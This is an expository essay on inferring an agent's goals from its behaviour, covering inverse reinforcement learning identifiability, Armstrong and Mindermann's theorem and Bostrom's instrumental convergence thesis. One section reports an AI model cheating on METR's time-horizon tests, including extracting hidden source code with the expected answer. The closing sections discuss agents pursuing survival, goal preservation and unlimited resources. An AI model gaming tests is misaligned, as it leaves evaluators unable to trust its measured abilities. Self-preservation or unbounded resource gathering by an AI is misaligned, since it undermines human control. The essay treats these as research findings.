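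Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that, for some choices between two actions, a noisily rational agent's policy reveals its reward function completely, while a perfectly rational agent's policy reveals nothing about it. The table above gives a simple case, for an observer who already knows that action a is better and wants to know only by how much.

### Biased agents

Systematic errors can also help reveal an agent's goals. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much it cared about speed. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whatever its reward function. When it planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead, it still merged there if it cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if it cared a lot. Telling four equally likely reward functions apart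 takes 2 bits of information. The driver's behaviour provided about 1 bit when it planned 3 steps ahead, and less than 0.01 bits when it planned 7.

They also tested eight kinds of bias in 20 randomly generated environments, with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, some degree of bias made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did, and optimism helped most. In a separate grid environment, a rational agent moved away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards was larger. An optimistic agent took the risk and headed for the larger reward, so an observer could tell which one was larger.

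Many other degrees of bias made inference harder, and the gains depend on the observer having a good model of the agent's errors. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased agents as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it didn't look far enough ahead to consider another one. The observer wrongly inferred that the other reward couldn't be much larger. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact degree was often enough to avoid such mistakes. All these agents were simulated, so it is less clear how well the results apply to people, whose biases are mixed and partly unknown.

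### Gambles

Even a perfect optimiser can reveal how strongly it prefers one thing to another when it chooses between gambles. Suppose it values a marble bridge at 1, a plank bridge at 0.7 and no bridge at 0. We offer it either a plank bridge for certain, or a marble bridge with probability p and otherwise no bridge. The gamble is worth p, so the agent takes it only if p is at least 0.7. If we start with p at 0.5 and halve the remaining range after each choice, we can find the value of the plank bridge to within 0.001 in ten choices. The agent's perfection helps here, because we never have to repeat an offer to check for a mistake.

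This works only if the agent faces a risk. If it can foresee the result of the draw, it takes the gamble exactly when it will win. If it has unlimited power, it can build the marble bridge whatever the result.

### Two discount factors or two environments

Choices between rewards now and rewards later also reveal how strong an agent's preferences are. In a made-up example, a noisily rational agent with precision 1 can have one reward now or another reward at the next step, and nothing else depends on its choice. The logarithm of its odds is then:

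ln(odds of choosing now) = reward now − γ × reward later

If an agent has a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 now is worth 0.1 more to it than a reward of 1 later. A reward of 10 now is also worth 0.1 more than a reward of 11 later, so an observer can't tell which pair of rewards the agent has. But for a second agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, the immediate reward is worth 0.5 more in the first case and 4.5 more in the second. That agent would choose the immediate reward about 62% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

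Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this. Their agents maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, which makes them noisily rational over a whole sequence of choices. Let λ be the weight on the bonus, which equals 1 divided by the precision, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The reward for that action is then:

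reward(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(s′)

This resembles Skalse and colleagues' formula for a perfect optimiser's rewards. Here, V(s) is the value of each state, and the unknown gap is replaced by λ ln π(a | s). The observer can calculate that term from the policy, so at the river only the three state values are still unknown.

The observer may also know the policy of a second agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor or environment. The formula must give the same rewards for both agents, so setting the two versions equal gives one equation for each action in each state. At the river, this makes six equations, with three unknown values for each agent. If the discount factors or environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward.

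Cao and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Using one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, they found reward functions that reproduced it almost exactly but were wrong. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether two situations differ enough to reveal an agent's reward function. For *n* states, 2*n* − 1 of the equations must be independent. If only the discount factor differs, this requires the available actions to have sufficiently varied effects on where the agent goes next. The river example passes the test, so the behaviour of two noisily rational agents with the same goal and different discount factors would reveal their reward function. The test could fail if both actions had the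 same effect in some state.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires two noisy agents with the same goal, and an observer who knows λ and both agents' full policies. As λ approaches 0, the agents become perfect optimisers and the usual ambiguity about their goal returns.

Knowing how patient agents are, as measured by their discount factors, is also important. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a small simulated environment in which an observer saw two agents without knowing their discount factors. For every pair of discount factors the observer might assume, there was a reward function that reproduced both agents' policies. About 40% of these reward functions gave poor results on new tasks.

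Even an observer who meets all these conditions can't learn how an agent values something that no action affects. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including what the agents do, then observing any number of agents won't identify the reward function. For example, an agent that loves sunshine but can't change the weather builds the same bridge as an agent that doesn't care about sunshine.

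An agent's limits reveal how it ranks the things it has to choose between, but they conceal its preferences about things it can't control. Not knowing those preferences is often harmless. In a simulated grid where wind pushed the agents around, Rolland and colleagues couldn't identify the reward function however many agents they observed, but observing four agents in different wind conditions was enough to work out the best policy for any other pattern of wind. They still wouldn't know how an agent would behave if it gained control of the wind, and an observer can't rule out that kind of change without knowing the limits of the agent's capabilities.

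### When the observer designs the environment

Amin and Singh show how much an observer can learn from a perfect optimiser by deciding where each action leads. They call this observer an "omnipotent experimenter", so here the observer has the unlimited power. The method has two stages:

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. The losers drop out, and the observer repeats this until only the best state is left. The worst state can be found in the same way.
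2. For every other state, the agent can either stay there or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent, as with the plank bridge.

One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states, an observer needs 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 10 to place every other state within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. After these 24 environments, the observer knows the agent's reward function almost exactly, apart from its units and zero point, unless the agent is indifferent between all states.

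Amin and Singh admit that such control is unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can only put up walls in a maze. Walls make some squares take longer to reach, so the agent's choices show how much delay it will accept to reach a square it prefers. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 will choose one of two squares, x or y, and stay there permanently. If it chooses y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) as much to it as x. If it chooses x when x is 10 steps away and y is still 4, then y is worth at most 0.8⁶ (about 26%) as much.

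With a single simulated maze, the observer always misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. Amin and Singh then had the observer choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes, the lowest average was 0.97, which the observer reached after 16 mazes when it chose them itself. So most of the improvement came from using different mazes, and choosing them carefully helped further.

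### When the observer can't change the situation

An observer who can't place the agent in new situations can't do any of this, but they might still learn from changes that happen on their own. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent in an environment that varies over time, such as a financial market, provided its goal stays the same. An observer could likewise learn about a limited builder by waiting for rivers to flood or timber to run short.

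Waiting for circumstances to change doesn't help an observer identify the goal of an agent with unlimited power, because a flood or a shortage doesn't change what the agent can do. If it can go from any state to any other, environments that look different give it the same options, so observing it in a second environment adds no new equations for working out its goal. The observer would need another agent with the same goal and a different discount factor, and would also have to know that the two agents' goals were the same.

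If the observer doesn't know the limits of an agent's capabilities, changes in the environment may alter the agent's options in ways the observer doesn't know. Cao and colleagues, and Amin and Singh, assume that the observer knows where each action can lead. Without that knowledge, the observer can misinterpret the agent's behaviour, for example by thinking a flood has cut it off from the far bank when it can swim.

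If the agent is a perfect optimiser with limited, known abilities, an observer can still learn from its limits but has no errors to learn from. Natural risks can replace the errors as evidence. Suppose the agent can build a bridge on a flood plain, where it would survive with probability p, or a less useful bridge on safe ground. Each choice shows whether the agent considers the more useful bridge worth the risk. The observer can't adjust p, so they have to hope that the agent faces risks close to the point where its choice would change. An observer who could stage the risks would have to consider whether the agent recognised them as a test.

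## Can goals be separated from competence when neither is known?

An agent's mistakes show how much it cares about something only if the observer knows how prone to mistakes it is. Suppose a noisily rational agent chooses a plank bridge over a rope bridge 88% of the time. If its precision is 2, the plank bridge is worth 1 more to it than the rope bridge. If its precision is 1, the plank bridge is worth 2 more. The logarithm of the odds is the precision multiplied by the difference in value, which is 2 in both cases. The agent therefore behaves identically in both cases, and longer observation would not distinguish them.

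For an agent whose precision never changes, this hardly matters, because doubling every value changes only the units. But precision can vary from task to task. Suppose a builder has a precision of 2 when choosing between bridges, which it knows well, and 1 when choosing between carvings, which are new to it. In both cases it picks the better option 88% of the time. An observer who assumes equal precision will conclude that the two choices matter equally to the builder, when the choice of carving matters twice as much.

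Precision can also be negative, in which case the agent usually picks the option it values less. If an agent with a precision of −2 values the rope bridge at 1 more than the plank bridge, the logarithm of its odds of choosing planks is −2 × −1 = 2, so it also chooses planks 88% of the time. We can't tell from its choices alone whether it likes planks, or likes rope and is reliably bad at getting it.

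### Any goal fits any behaviour

This confusion is completely general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They describe an agent by its reward function R and its planner p, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy π, including the agent's errors and biases:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and tries to infer the planner and the reward function from them. Watching the agent longer would provide no new information, because the observer can already predict everything it does.

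Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner turns every reward function into that policy.

The river example has eight policies and four reward functions, those of the crosser, the decorator, the nature lover and the bridge hater. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 planners and 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 planner-reward pairs. Once the observer sees the agent build, cross and stay on the far bank, only an eighth of the pairs, or 2,048, still fit. Exactly 512 of these belong to each reward function, so if every planner is equally likely, the behaviour is no evidence about the agent's goal.

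When an agent's competence is unknown, watching it in more environments doesn't reduce the ambiguity about its goals, though it could if we knew the agent was a perfect optimiser. We can treat any collection of environments as one large environment, and the theorem still applies. The agent might be competent in some parts of it and incompetent in others.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what a person wants is itself a fact about them. It fits better when the observer intends to act on the person's behalf and must decide which of their habits to respect and which to treat as mistakes.

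### What a wrong guess could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits how well a helper's plan can do across all the goals an agent might have. The plan's regret is the value of the best possible plan minus the value of the helper's plan, both judged by the agent's true goal. For any plan, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any plan could have under any reward function.

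The reason is that every goal has an opposite. Suppose the best plan for some goal scores 10, the worst scores 0 and the helper's plan scores 4. If the agent has that goal, the regret is 10 − 4 = 6. If it has the opposite goal, it wants the lowest possible score, and the regret is 4 − 0 = 4. The two regrets add up to 10 for every plan, so one of them is always at least 5.

This limit applies only to the worst case. A helper with good reason to think the opposite goal is improbable needn't worry much about it. But that reason can't come from the agent's behaviour, because both goals fit whatever the agent does.

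### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, doesn't solve the problem of separating goals from competence, even though a planner that ignores the agent's goal looks contrived. They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

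Here are five explanations of the same policy at the river:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Finds the best plan | 1 for being on the far bank |
| Indifferent | Builds, crosses and stays, whatever the goal | 0 for everything |
| Tailor-made | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for any other |
| Reversed tailor-made | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for any other |
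| Reversed sensible | Finds the worst plan | −1 for being on the far bank |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent pair and the two tailor-made pairs degenerate. Any pair that fits yields the policy when its planner is applied to its reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

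The reversed sensible pair describes an agent that wants to avoid the far bank and always chooses the plan that takes it there. Its description is only two minus signs longer than that of the sensible pair, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate explanations. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer than the policy does. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero everywhere, while penalising only complex planners favours the tailor-made pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but some mixtures of them still qualify. For example, the agent might act without regard to any goal on the near bank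 and pursue a tailor-made goal on the far one.

It is less certain that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this about human beings and give several reasons. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and in one experiment some participants changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument for the other side. An explanation that matched human judgement would need answers to many such questions that the person's policy doesn't provide.

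The conjecture seems plausible for people but not for every agent. The shortest description of what a chess program does in every position may well be that it searches for moves that lead to checkmate. That description already contains a planner and a goal, so the sensible pair of planner and goal would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Occam's razor would then give no reason to reject the sensible pair or to prefer it.

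### What counts as a reasonable language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is "0" and every other pair is enormously long. An object's complexity in one language differs from its complexity in another by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be as large as we like, depending on the languages chosen.

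They therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages. A language is reasonable if turning any pair that fits into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most c bits to its length, where c is a number that seems small enough. The result follows almost immediately from this definition, so the argument depends mostly on whether the definition is fair. It seems fair, because in ordinary programming languages a short loop finds the action with the highest reward, and a minus sign reverses the reward. An observer could make the sensible pair the simplest by designing a language with short names for common human wants and long names for perverse ones, but this would build the observer's own beliefs about people into the language.

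The size of c matters, though, because a common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the sensible pair starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as its reverse. But that advantage also comes from the notation. Engineers often describe a machine as minimising a cost. In a language with a built-in command for minimising and none for maximising, the reversed pair would be shorter and therefore more probable under the same prior.

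On the usual meaning of "goal", the two pairs are different explanations, even though minimising a cost of −1 is the same as maximising a reward of 1. They would be the same explanation in different notation if an agent's goal were simply whatever its behaviour tends to bring about, but people can fail at things they want. A gambler who loses his savings every month doesn't necessarily want to lose them. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar criticism of revealed preference, which they think often works well enough but can go too far.

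In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that holding, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both goals, and both are quite natural, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

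Alice would reach her decision differently depending on her goal. To win money, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. To flatter Bob, she would estimate that chance from his behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that Alice's algorithm could therefore reveal a goal that her action doesn't, if we know what its variables stand for. They add that we could normally find out by watching her when she knows Bob's cards, but that we already assume a great deal whenever we interpret someone's behaviour.

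### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. If the theorem is right, they must be relying on more than the person's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. They must also hold what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

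Such assumptions enter the likelihood of a policy through the probability of each planner:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This sum cannot be computed until the observer supplies P(p). In an invented example, an agent builds, crosses and stays, and the observer asks whether it wants to be on the far bank or to avoid it. A perfect planner always picks the best of the eight policies, a perfectly wrong one always picks the worst, and a random one picks each with equal probability.

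| Assumed planners | Likelihood if it wants the far bank | Likelihood if it wants to avoid it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% perfect, 10% random | 0.9125 | 0.0125 | 73 |
| 90% perfect, 10% perfectly wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 50% perfect, 50% perfectly wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% perfect, 90% perfectly wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 |

The behaviour is the same in every row, so only the assumption changes how strong the evidence is and which goal it favours. There is a good argument against the last two rows. An agent that always fails needs as much skill as one that always succeeds, because it has to find the best plan to do the opposite. It is hard to see how evolution, or an engineer who wanted a useful machine, would produce such an agent. But this argument relies on knowing where the agent came from, which we can't learn from its policy.

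Armstrong and Mindermann hope that an observer who starts with a few modest assumptions about people could learn the rest from data. These assumptions would need to be stronger than simplicity but weaker than noisy rationality. They also say that people can't have learned their own normative assumptions from observation. The theorem supports this for observations of behaviour, but it doesn't cover other kinds of evidence, such as studies of the brain.

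These assumptions also affect what we count as manipulation. Suppose a woman ignores a product until she sees a manipulative advertisement, then buys it. She may be rational throughout and want the product whenever she has seen the advertisement. Or she may never have wanted it, and the advertisement overrode her judgement. Both explanations fit everything she does. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this case and argue that any reasonable prior would make the first explanation very improbable. They warn that a machine designed to satisfy people's wants might act on that explanation anyway, if the new want was much easier to satisfy than the old one.

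Sober's critique of the design argument has the same structure. He sums over pairs of goals and abilities, and he thinks nobody can justify the weights on those pairs for a designer of organisms. Armstrong and Mindermann sum over planners, whose weights behaviour can't provide. In both cases, a tailor-made goal fits the observations perfectly but predicts nothing new, whether a designer wanted exactly this eye or an agent gets a reward for exactly these actions.

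Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't count failed predictions against the tailor-made goal, because someone who knows the whole policy has nothing left to predict. Real observers always have more behaviour to see, so they can favour a goal that keeps predicting correctly over one that they have to replace at each river. However, they can't rule out the reversed sensible pair this way, because it gives the same prediction as the sensible pair at every river. To rule it out, they need an assumption about planners. People may be able to trust such assumptions about one another because they are built alike, but they have less reason to trust them about an agent with a very different origin.

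### If the agent is a perfect optimiser

Suppose the observer knows that the agent is a perfect optimiser, which fixes the planner. This rules out the indifferent planner and the one that finds the worst plan, and therefore both reversed pairs. It also rules out false beliefs. If Alice were a perfect optimiser, she would know Bob's cards, and an observer who also knew them could work out from her call whether she wanted the money or wanted Bob to have it.

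The tailor-made goal still fits the behaviour, because an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each action it takes, and 0 for any other, can't do better than to act as it does. The observer also still can't distinguish the crosser from the nature lover or the bridge hater. But they can no longer make every goal fit by choosing a suitable planner. For example, an agent that cared only about avoiding the far bank would never cross the bridge.

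An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is a perfect optimiser because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a goal can be constructed to make any policy optimal. An agent that builds a bridge, knocks it down and builds it again may be confused, or it may be a perfect optimiser whose goal is to build bridges.

For the same reason, behaviour can't prove that an agent makes mistakes. The builder's choices under two budgets fitted no single strict ranking of bridges and carvings, but they do fit a ranking that can differ from site to site. To conclude that the builder made a mistake, the observer has to assume that its goal is the same at every site.

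Judging competence is harder still when the agent is more capable than the observer. An observer usually has to know of a better action to recognise a mistake, and a novice watching a chess grandmaster doesn't. The novice could wait for the result, but a defeat counts against the grandmaster's skill only if the grandmaster was trying to win. In losing chess, a variant in which players try to get rid of their own pieces, giving away a queen can be a good move.

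The observer therefore needs some other reason to believe that the agent is a perfect optimiser. Philosophers who discuss an all-knowing God who never acts irrationally include perfect optimisation in their definition of God. A programmer can check a noughts-and-crosses program against every possible position, but only after deciding that the program is supposed to win. When the limit of the agent's capabilities is unknown, the observer has neither a definition nor a check of this kind, and has to consider many possible planners.

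### Learning biases and goals together

In 2015, before Armstrong and Mindermann published their theorem, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to identify an agent's preferences along with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. The theorem doesn't contradict their work, because choosing a short list of biases is already a normative assumption. The list leaves out, for example, an agent that always does the reverse of what it wants. Other researchers later added errors in hierarchical planning and different attitudes to risk.

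A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in two separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, they concluded that this approach has significant practical difficulties. One reason to separate the steps is that an algorithm that learns both at once from the same behaviour, with a bias towards simple pairs of planner and reward function, runs into the degenerate pairs. An observer could learn the planner first from tasks where they already know the agent's goals, but they would need some way of knowing those goals and would have to assume that the agent plans the same way in other tasks.

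Later researchers have mostly accepted that any model of the planner will be somewhat wrong, and have studied how much this matters. In some of Chan and colleagues' simulations, knowing the kind of bias but not its degree was often enough to infer the reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) derive mathematically exactly how far an agent's policy can depart from each of the standard models before an observer relying on that model draws faulty conclusions about the agent's reward function.

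Getting a constant precision wrong is harmless because it changes only the units, but Skalse and Abate found that even small mistakes in the discount factor matter.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also considers small disturbances in the policy, which can matter. Suppose one agent picks the worse of two bridges once in 1,000 choices and another does so once in 10,000. Their behaviour is almost the same, but an observer who assumes that both have a precision of 1 will infer that the bridges differ in value by 6.9 for the first agent and 9.2 for the second. If the second agent makes fewer mistakes because it is more careful, the observer has mistaken competence for a stronger preference.

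An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues (2020) found the consequences of this can be catastrophic. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the limits of the agent's capabilities are unknown.

### When the agent's preferences change with time

So far, the agents have had a constant discount factor, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In its simplest form, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and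 the benefits at the step after that have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0.

- Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining and exercising is better than going home.
- After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

An agent that doesn't foresee this change will buy the membership and then go home. An observer who assumes that the agent has a constant discount factor and values going home at 0 can explain this only by supposing that the agent likes paying for memberships, or at least doesn't mind. In fact, the agent dislikes paying and bought the membership to get fit.

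It isn't obvious whether the agent made a mistake when it went home or changed its mind. Skalse and Abate point out that an agent without a constant discount factor has no single best policy, because the best plan depends on when we ask. They therefore construct three models of how it might behave, and prove that observers generally can't infer enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. This ambiguity can do harm even if the environment stays the same, which it couldn't if the discount factor were constant.

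### A measurement that depends on the goal

Testers who measure competence face the reverse problem, because they must assume something about the agent's goal. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

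METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so it has to decide how to treat the attempts that involved cheating. The estimated 50% time horizon depends heavily on this decision:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

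The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. An attempt that relied on cheating is a failure if we suppose the model was trying to do the task as set, but a success if we suppose it was trying to pass the tests by any available means. Either way, we don't know whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

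METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Some of the attempts it marked as failures may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of what the task allowed, rather than a lack of skill or a wish to cheat.

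## Do different goals lead capable agents to the same behaviour?

Even if an observer knows exactly how competent an agent is, they may be unable to identify its goal, because the same action can serve many goals. A student who saves money might want a car, a degree or a wedding. Saving is a sensible first step towards all three, so watching her save doesn't show which she wants.

### Two theses about capable agents

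In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes two theses about very capable agents. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant planner could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an agent that badly wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

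The orthogonality thesis is about which pairings of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally probable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version, in which almost any pairing is possible in every environment, from a weak one, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. It claims to give counterexamples only to the strong version. Even if only the weak version is true, an observer can't assume that a very intelligent agent must be curious or kind.

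Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of π has a reason to survive, because it can't calculate anything after it is destroyed, and a reason to gather matter and energy for building computers.

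Modest goals can also lead an agent to gather resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. If using resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop. An agent that cares only about its home planet could also gather resources from the rest of the cosmos to build defences for it. Unlimited resource gathering is therefore poor evidence that an agent's goal is unlimited.

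Philosophers dispute some items on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom himself describes cases where an agent would change its goals, for example to make its promises credible.

### What shared behaviour is worth as evidence

Bostrom presents convergence as a way to predict what an agent will do without knowing its final goal. But the easier it is to predict an action without knowing the goal, the less the action reveals about the goal. If every goal makes the action equally probable, the likelihood ratio between any two goals is 1.

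Suppose, with invented figures, that a builder at the river can buy timber or carving tools:

| Observation | Probability if it wants to cross | Probability if it wants to decorate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys timber once | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 for crossing |
| Buys timber ten times out of ten | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.7 for crossing |
| Declines to buy timber once | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 for decorating |
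| Buys carving tools | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 for decorating |

One purchase of carving tools is far stronger evidence than ten purchases of timber. Cancelling it out would take about 72 timber purchases in a row, and even a builder that wanted to cross would rarely buy timber that many times in a row, because it declines one offer in twenty. Each refusal halves the ratio in favour of crossing. On average, the observer would have to watch about 234 offers before the timber offers alone favoured crossing by 50 to 1.

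Bostrom's thesis is only that many agents are *likely* to pursue these subgoals, which doesn't guarantee ratios this close to 1. If one goal leads to buying timber with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.55, both make a purchase likely, but ten independent purchases favour the first goal by more than 350 to 1. If both goals lead to buying timber only 10% of the time, a purchase is no evidence for either. An action hides a goal only if it is about equally probable under the alternatives, whether or not it is common.

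### Why preparation hides its purpose

We can think of an agent's ultimate intent as what it would do if it had unlimited influence over the world. An agent with less influence has to pursue subgoals first, and an observer mainly sees those. If an agent fells trees, saws them into planks and stacks the planks to dry, we become more and more certain that it wants timber, but we don't learn what the timber is for.

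To see why, assume that the builder would do none of this unless it wanted timber. Then:

P(O | goal) = P(O | wants timber) × P(wants timber | goal)

If the builder gets timber the same way whatever the timber is for, the first factor is the same for every goal and cancels out of the likelihood ratio. With the figures above, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and watching more felling, sawing and stacking doesn't change it. The ten purchases reached 1.7 only because we treated each as a separate decision. If the builder decided once that it needed timber and then bought ten loads, the loads count as one observation.

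However, a builder often chooses materials to suit its purpose. If a decorator would choose oak 90% of the time and a crosser only 20%, choosing oak favours decoration by 4.5 to 1. But this evidence disappears if the builder can easily swap one wood for another, because both builders would then take whichever was cheapest and trade it later if necessary. An agent's purpose is particularly hard to infer when it gathers money or energy, which are easy to convert into other things. Agents also have a reason to make their resources more interchangeable, for example by building machines that turn one form of energy into another, and this makes their goals harder to infer even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

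Widely shared subgoals are also the ones an observer is most likely to see. For example, 100 agents with different final goals might have ten possible subgoals between them, one that serves 91 of the agents and nine that each serve one of the rest. An observer would then see 91% of the agents pursuing the same subgoal, even though it is the only one of the ten that is widely shared.

An agent's purpose can still show in several ways:

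- **The version it chooses.** If swapping is expensive, a builder that pays extra for oak probably has a use for oak in particular.
- **The harm it accepts.** A builder that clears the whole forest for timber is unlikely to want the forest left alone.
- **Its choice of means.** If it could get the same timber without killing the fish in the river but doesn't bother, it probably cares little about fish.
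- **What its methods say about it.** A builder that draws up plans for a whole city may have larger aims than one that plans a single bridge.

The harm an agent accepts and the means it chooses can rule out whole families of goals, although they rarely single one out. An observer also has to recognise these signs. We best understand activities that serve goals like ours, so we may miss the ones that would show how an agent's goals differ. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might pursue even a convergent subgoal in ways that wouldn't readily occur to us.

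### Two mathematical models

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a version of the convergence thesis for a simple universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, which can use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and always follows a strategy that makes the sum of these values as high as possible, so it is a perfect optimiser.

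Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a way of acting in h that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. They prove three theorems:

1. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy extracts new resources from h.
2. If a cheap lunch would supply resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy extracts new resources from h.
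3. This remains true if the agent cares about h, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the state of h could matter to it.

The second theorem holds because the cheap lunch lets the agent do better outside h than it could without h's resources. The agent values h the same whether or not it takes them, so a strategy that takes nothing from h can't be the best.

Their example is a universe in which every region contains the same number of bits, each set to 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. If the agent is indifferent to a region h, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as h has bits, it burns every bit in h except perhaps one.

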